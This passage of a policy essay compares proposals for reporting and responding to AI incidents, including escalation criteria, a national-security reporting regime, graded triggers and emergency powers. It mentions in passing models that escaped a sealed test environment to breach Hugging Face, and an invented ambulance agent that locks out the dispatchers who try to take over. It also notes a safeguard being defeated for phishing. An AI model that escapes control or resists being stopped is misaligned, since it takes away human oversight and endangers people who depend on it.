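The European Union's AI Act requires more. Its definition of a serious incident includes a single death, serious harm to someone's health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report such incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to fifteen days. But *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) says the Act largely excludes tools that a company builds for its own use and never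 means to sell. The Act may therefore not cover the main model behind the breach, which OpenAI never intended to release.

Other dangerous industries report much earlier. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) gives the example of an American nuclear plant whose secondary containment stopped working for eight hours in 2024. The owner had to tell the regulator, even though nothing suggested a meltdown was imminent. If AI developers had a similar duty, officials would learn of the near misses that Leicht expects the public to ignore.

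### When to tell other countries

Gomez and colleagues wanted a common way for governments to decide which AI incidents need an international response. In their method, an official works through eight questions to decide whether to escalate the incident, send other countries an alert, or discard it.

1. Was an AI system a cause? The official also records how confident she is. If the evidence is thin, the incident stays in the process while investigators look for more.
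2. Is the system in scope? The proposal excludes no field.
3. Has the system given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model, with no confirmation that they are contained? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can correct the system or shut it down? If the answer to any of these is yes, escalate at once.
4. Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? If so, the official adds up their harm and judges them as one incident. She looks back about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 for a similar kind of use, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
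5. Has the harm reached either of the top two levels of a five-level severity scale? If so, escalate.
6. Has harm occurred in more than one country, or is it spreading across borders so that containing it needs action abroad? If so, escalate.
7. Has a contained incident done permanent damage with consequences for other countries? If so, escalate.
8. Did the incident nearly cause severe harm, through a fault that other developers' or countries' systems may share? If so, send an alert.

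The third question follows a precedent in health. Governments must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. For the seventh question, officials start from the worst estimate that the first reports support and lower it later, because a government that mistakes permanent damage for temporary damage may lose the chance to limit it.

Gomez and colleagues tried the questions on ten real incidents. Five led to escalation, two led to an alert, and the team discarded three. One discarded case was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets, which they treated as out of scope even though their second question doesn't exclude any field.

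The severity scale worked badly for psychological harm and sexual deepfakes. At the peak of the Grok scandal in January 2026, users were producing about 6,700 images an hour, but the harm didn't reach the fourth level in any category because the scale mostly measures tangible losses. The incident led to escalation only because it crossed borders.

Continuing harms also pose a problem for the sixth question's test. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A harm like that would always meet the test, and people soon stop treating a permanent emergency as an emergency. The researchers suggest watching instead for a rise above the normal rate, as banks do with fraud.

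### The national-security regime

Ortega, of Apollo Research, designed a system for one country, the United States, and only for extreme threats. It has three phases.

In the first phase, a company writes a "national security case" before it releases a frontier system. This is a structured argument, with test results, that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of, for example, a large cyberattack, a biological weapon or loss of control. Any later event that weakens a claim in the case counts as an incident. In the second phase, the company must notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, and the agency coordinates containment if necessary. In the third phase, the agency can demand records and access to the model to find out what went wrong. It can then require every relevant company to correct the same weakness.

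Ortega imagines a criminal who uses an AI system to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The AI company had claimed that its safeguards would withstand attempts to get round them, so this counts as a reportable incident. The company phones the agency six hours after discovering the misuse. The agency warns the grid operator and passes what it knows to the police. Twenty days later, the agency starts a full investigation, finds the trick that defeated the safeguard, and orders other companies to test for it.

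The main advantage is that the company decides much of what counts as an incident before it is under pressure. An engineer on night duty can compare the event with a written claim, which is easier than judging whether it "could plausibly" lead to a disaster. But a company would have a reason to claim as little as possible, so Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release. The proposal doesn't settle how much an event has to weaken a claim to count as an incident. It also covers only systems that companies have released, so it wouldn't have covered the model behind the Hugging Face breach unless a government had extended it to internal use.

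### The ambulance failure under both proposals

Suppose the agent in the invented ambulance case ran on a frontier model and simply stopped working. AI was clearly a cause, but the case meets none of the criteria for immediate escalation, and the official knows of no related incident. Forty deaths would presumably reach one of the top two severity levels, so the official would escalate the case at the fifth question.

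This result is odd because everything happened in one city. Gomez and colleagues themselves write that a severe incident is a domestic matter if one country can deal with it. Other governments would want to know whether their cities use the same agent, but an alert would be enough for that.

Under the national-security regime, the company would probably have nothing to report, because the claims in its case are about cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and an ordinary breakdown doesn't weaken any of them.

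Suppose the agent locked out the dispatchers who tried to take over, and its developer needed six hours to regain control. The official would escalate the incident in the first hour, before the death toll was known. The company would have to notify the agency within a day, because it had claimed that people could always stop the system. The agency could warn every other city that used the agent, then read the records to learn why it had locked the dispatchers out.

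| What happened | Escalation criteria | National-security regime | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks down; forty people die | Escalate | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| Agent breaks down; engineers restore it before the first call | Alert, if other systems may share the fault | Probably no report | No report |
| Agent locks out staff; forty people die | Escalate at once | Report within 24 hours | Report |
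| Agent locks out staff; nobody comes to harm | Escalate at once | Report within 24 hours | No report, unless it dangerously deceived its developer |

Under the national-security regime, the outcome depends only on whether the company was wrong about its system, not on whether anyone died. The regime is therefore good at catching early signs of a larger danger but poor at catching ordinary accidents. California's law would not cover the ordinary breakdown that killed forty people or, in most cases, the lockout, which caused no deaths. The European Union's law would eventually cover the deaths because it lists emergency dispatch as a high-risk use, but its rules for high-risk uses don't apply until December 2027.

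### Finding out what the AI did

Investigators can work quickly only if the evidence still exists. In the ambulance case they would need the agent's instructions, a record of its actions and the exact version of the model. A law could require companies to keep these for a fixed period and hand them over within hours of a serious incident. Investigators would also need permission to run the model themselves, so they could try to reproduce the failure.

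Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that already test frontier models, a formal role in crisis response. Institutes in allied countries could form joint teams that travel to an incident at short notice. They could also publish joint findings, which a suspicious public or a rival government would find harder to dismiss than findings from one country.

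Some harms may have no single cause. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. People still disagree about who or what was responsible. If AI agents caused harm in a similar way, a government that waited to identify a culprit might never act. It would do better to record how sure it is about the cause and take the precautions that make sense at that level of confidence.

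Legislators also need reliable information early. In November 2026, House members formed the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, partly as a rapid-response body for AI incidents. The caucus could have the same experts brief members of both parties within days of an incident, before each party has settled on its own account of what happened. Like other caucuses, it can't pass bills or compel witnesses to appear.

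### Drafts and triggers

Drafting a bill before an event saves time afterward and gives critics a chance to find its faults before anyone is in a hurry. But a draft doesn't secure the votes to pass it, as the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act found after the breach.

Treaties can also be prepared in advance. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "off-the-shelf" agreements in which governments settle the scope, main duties and wording beforehand, and leave other parts open to be adapted to the crisis. Their example is a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol that limits hydrofluorocarbons, gases that had replaced CFCs and turned out to warm the climate. American officials led the drafting years before enough governments were willing to agree. Talks before a crisis are also easier in one respect, because a government can help write a text without promising to sign it.

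Legislators can go further than drafting a rule by adopting it now with a trigger, an event that will bring it into force. The trigger might be a harm, or a test showing that a model can do something dangerous. No vote is needed after the event, when the affected companies would have most to lose and would lobby hardest. A trigger based on a test also suits those who think waiting for a harm would be too late, because it can bring the rule into force before anyone is hurt.

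Mehta proposes a trigger that works by degrees, like the rules that make banks hold more capital as they take on more risk. Each model gets a score:

Score = C × A × R

The score is C × A × R, where C is the computing power used to train the model, A is its autonomy and R is its reach into other systems. A and R each range from 0 to 1. As the score rises, the developer must add controls, such as tighter network isolation or independent audits. For example, a model with C of 100, A of 0.5 and R of 0.1 scores 5. If the developer then connects it to many more customers' systems and R rises to 0.4, the score rises to 20, and stricter controls apply without any new law.

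The formula underrates a capable model in a sealed test environment, scoring it as almost harmless because its reach is close to zero. The models that broke into Hugging Face were in such an environment until they got out. Mehta therefore sets a minimum value of R for very capable models and lets a failed safety test tighten the controls whatever the score. The scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot, because the American agencies that might run it have no authority to demand incident reports or enforce the controls.

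Mengesha proposes that companies and public bodies commit in advance to how they would respond to an incident. A public authority would describe a set of possible incidents. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do in each one and what would trigger that action. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if its trigger occurred and it did nothing.

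Companies have reason to resist fixed triggers because they want to stay free to decide, especially if a competitor hasn't made the same promise. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without similar safeguards. Triggers are also hard to set accurately. One that goes off too easily wastes money and loses people's trust, while one that is too hard to set off gives false comfort. The people who set a trigger can't know in advance which mistake they are making, so they need to be able to revise it.

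### Emergency powers and channels between governments

Even a good trigger won't cover everything, so governments may also need a general power to act in an emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues propose a power that officials could use only under conditions set in law beforehand. It would let them demand data from companies quickly and impose temporary restrictions on AI systems. Officials would have to act openly, and courts could review their actions.

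The Patriot Act suggests adding two limits to the power to restrict a system. The power should lapse within weeks unless the legislature renews it, and officials should have to publish each use. With those limits, a government could stop a dangerous agent on the first day without gaining permanent power over the industry. Without such a law, officials have to use a power meant for something else, as the Commerce Department did in its June 2026 order against Anthropic.

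Governments also need a way to reach one another. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between them. The channel for AI incidents that the United States announced with China in September 2026 could serve a similar purpose. It would help most if the two sides agreed in advance which incidents to raise, perhaps starting from the eight questions. An official who reports a failure reveals a weakness to a rival, so each government will want to know that the other would report its own failures too.

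Wilkinson and colleagues think large multilateral meetings are too slow for an emergency but can give countries a common vocabulary beforehand. Nuclear officials already have one, the international scale that rates accidents from 1 to 7. Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest that countries such as Singapore, Switzerland or Qatar could offer neutral places to negotiate.

### Objections to preparing

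Opponents of regulation can prepare as well, and they often have more money. In November 2026 some Republicans already had a bill to loosen regulation and were looking for a chance to pass it. An AI company can keep its own experts ready to say that a disaster was the customer's fault. Opponents can do this whether or not advocates of regulation prepare drafts of their own. But this is a reason for advocates to favour incident reports and independent investigators, which help whoever turns out to be right, including a company that did nothing wrong. These should therefore be easier to agree on now than a ready-made limit on AI development.

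Planning to use a disaster can also seem callous. Wilkinson and colleagues say they don't want a crisis and call their approach "explicitly second-best". Nobody accuses hospitals of hoping for mass casualties when they plan for them, but an advocate differs from a hospital because a deadly disaster may get her a law she has wanted for years.

An advocate who opposes a modest safety measure now because it would weaken the case for a stronger one later is putting people at risk to help her campaign. She can instead support the modest measure and publish her draft of the stronger one before any harm occurs, so that the public can later check whether the draft fits what happened. After an event, she can ask the family before using a victim's name, and drop any claim that the investigation doesn't support. She will still be tempted to see every accident as proof that her draft was right.

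The last objection is that plans may be written for the wrong disaster. Britain had a pandemic strategy when COVID-19 arrived, but it dated from 2011 and was for influenza. The official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. A plan for the theft of an AI model might be equally unhelpful after a market crash caused by AI.

It is safer to prepare abilities that are useful in many emergencies, such as getting records from a company, switching a system off and reaching the right official abroad, than to write detailed rules for one kind of harm. Rehearsing is also useful because it can expose gaps. When Gomez and colleagues applied their questions to real cases, they found that their severity scale barely worked for psychological harm. Officials who spend a day on an invented incident may find simpler problems, for example that nobody has a phone number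 for the developer that works outside office hours.
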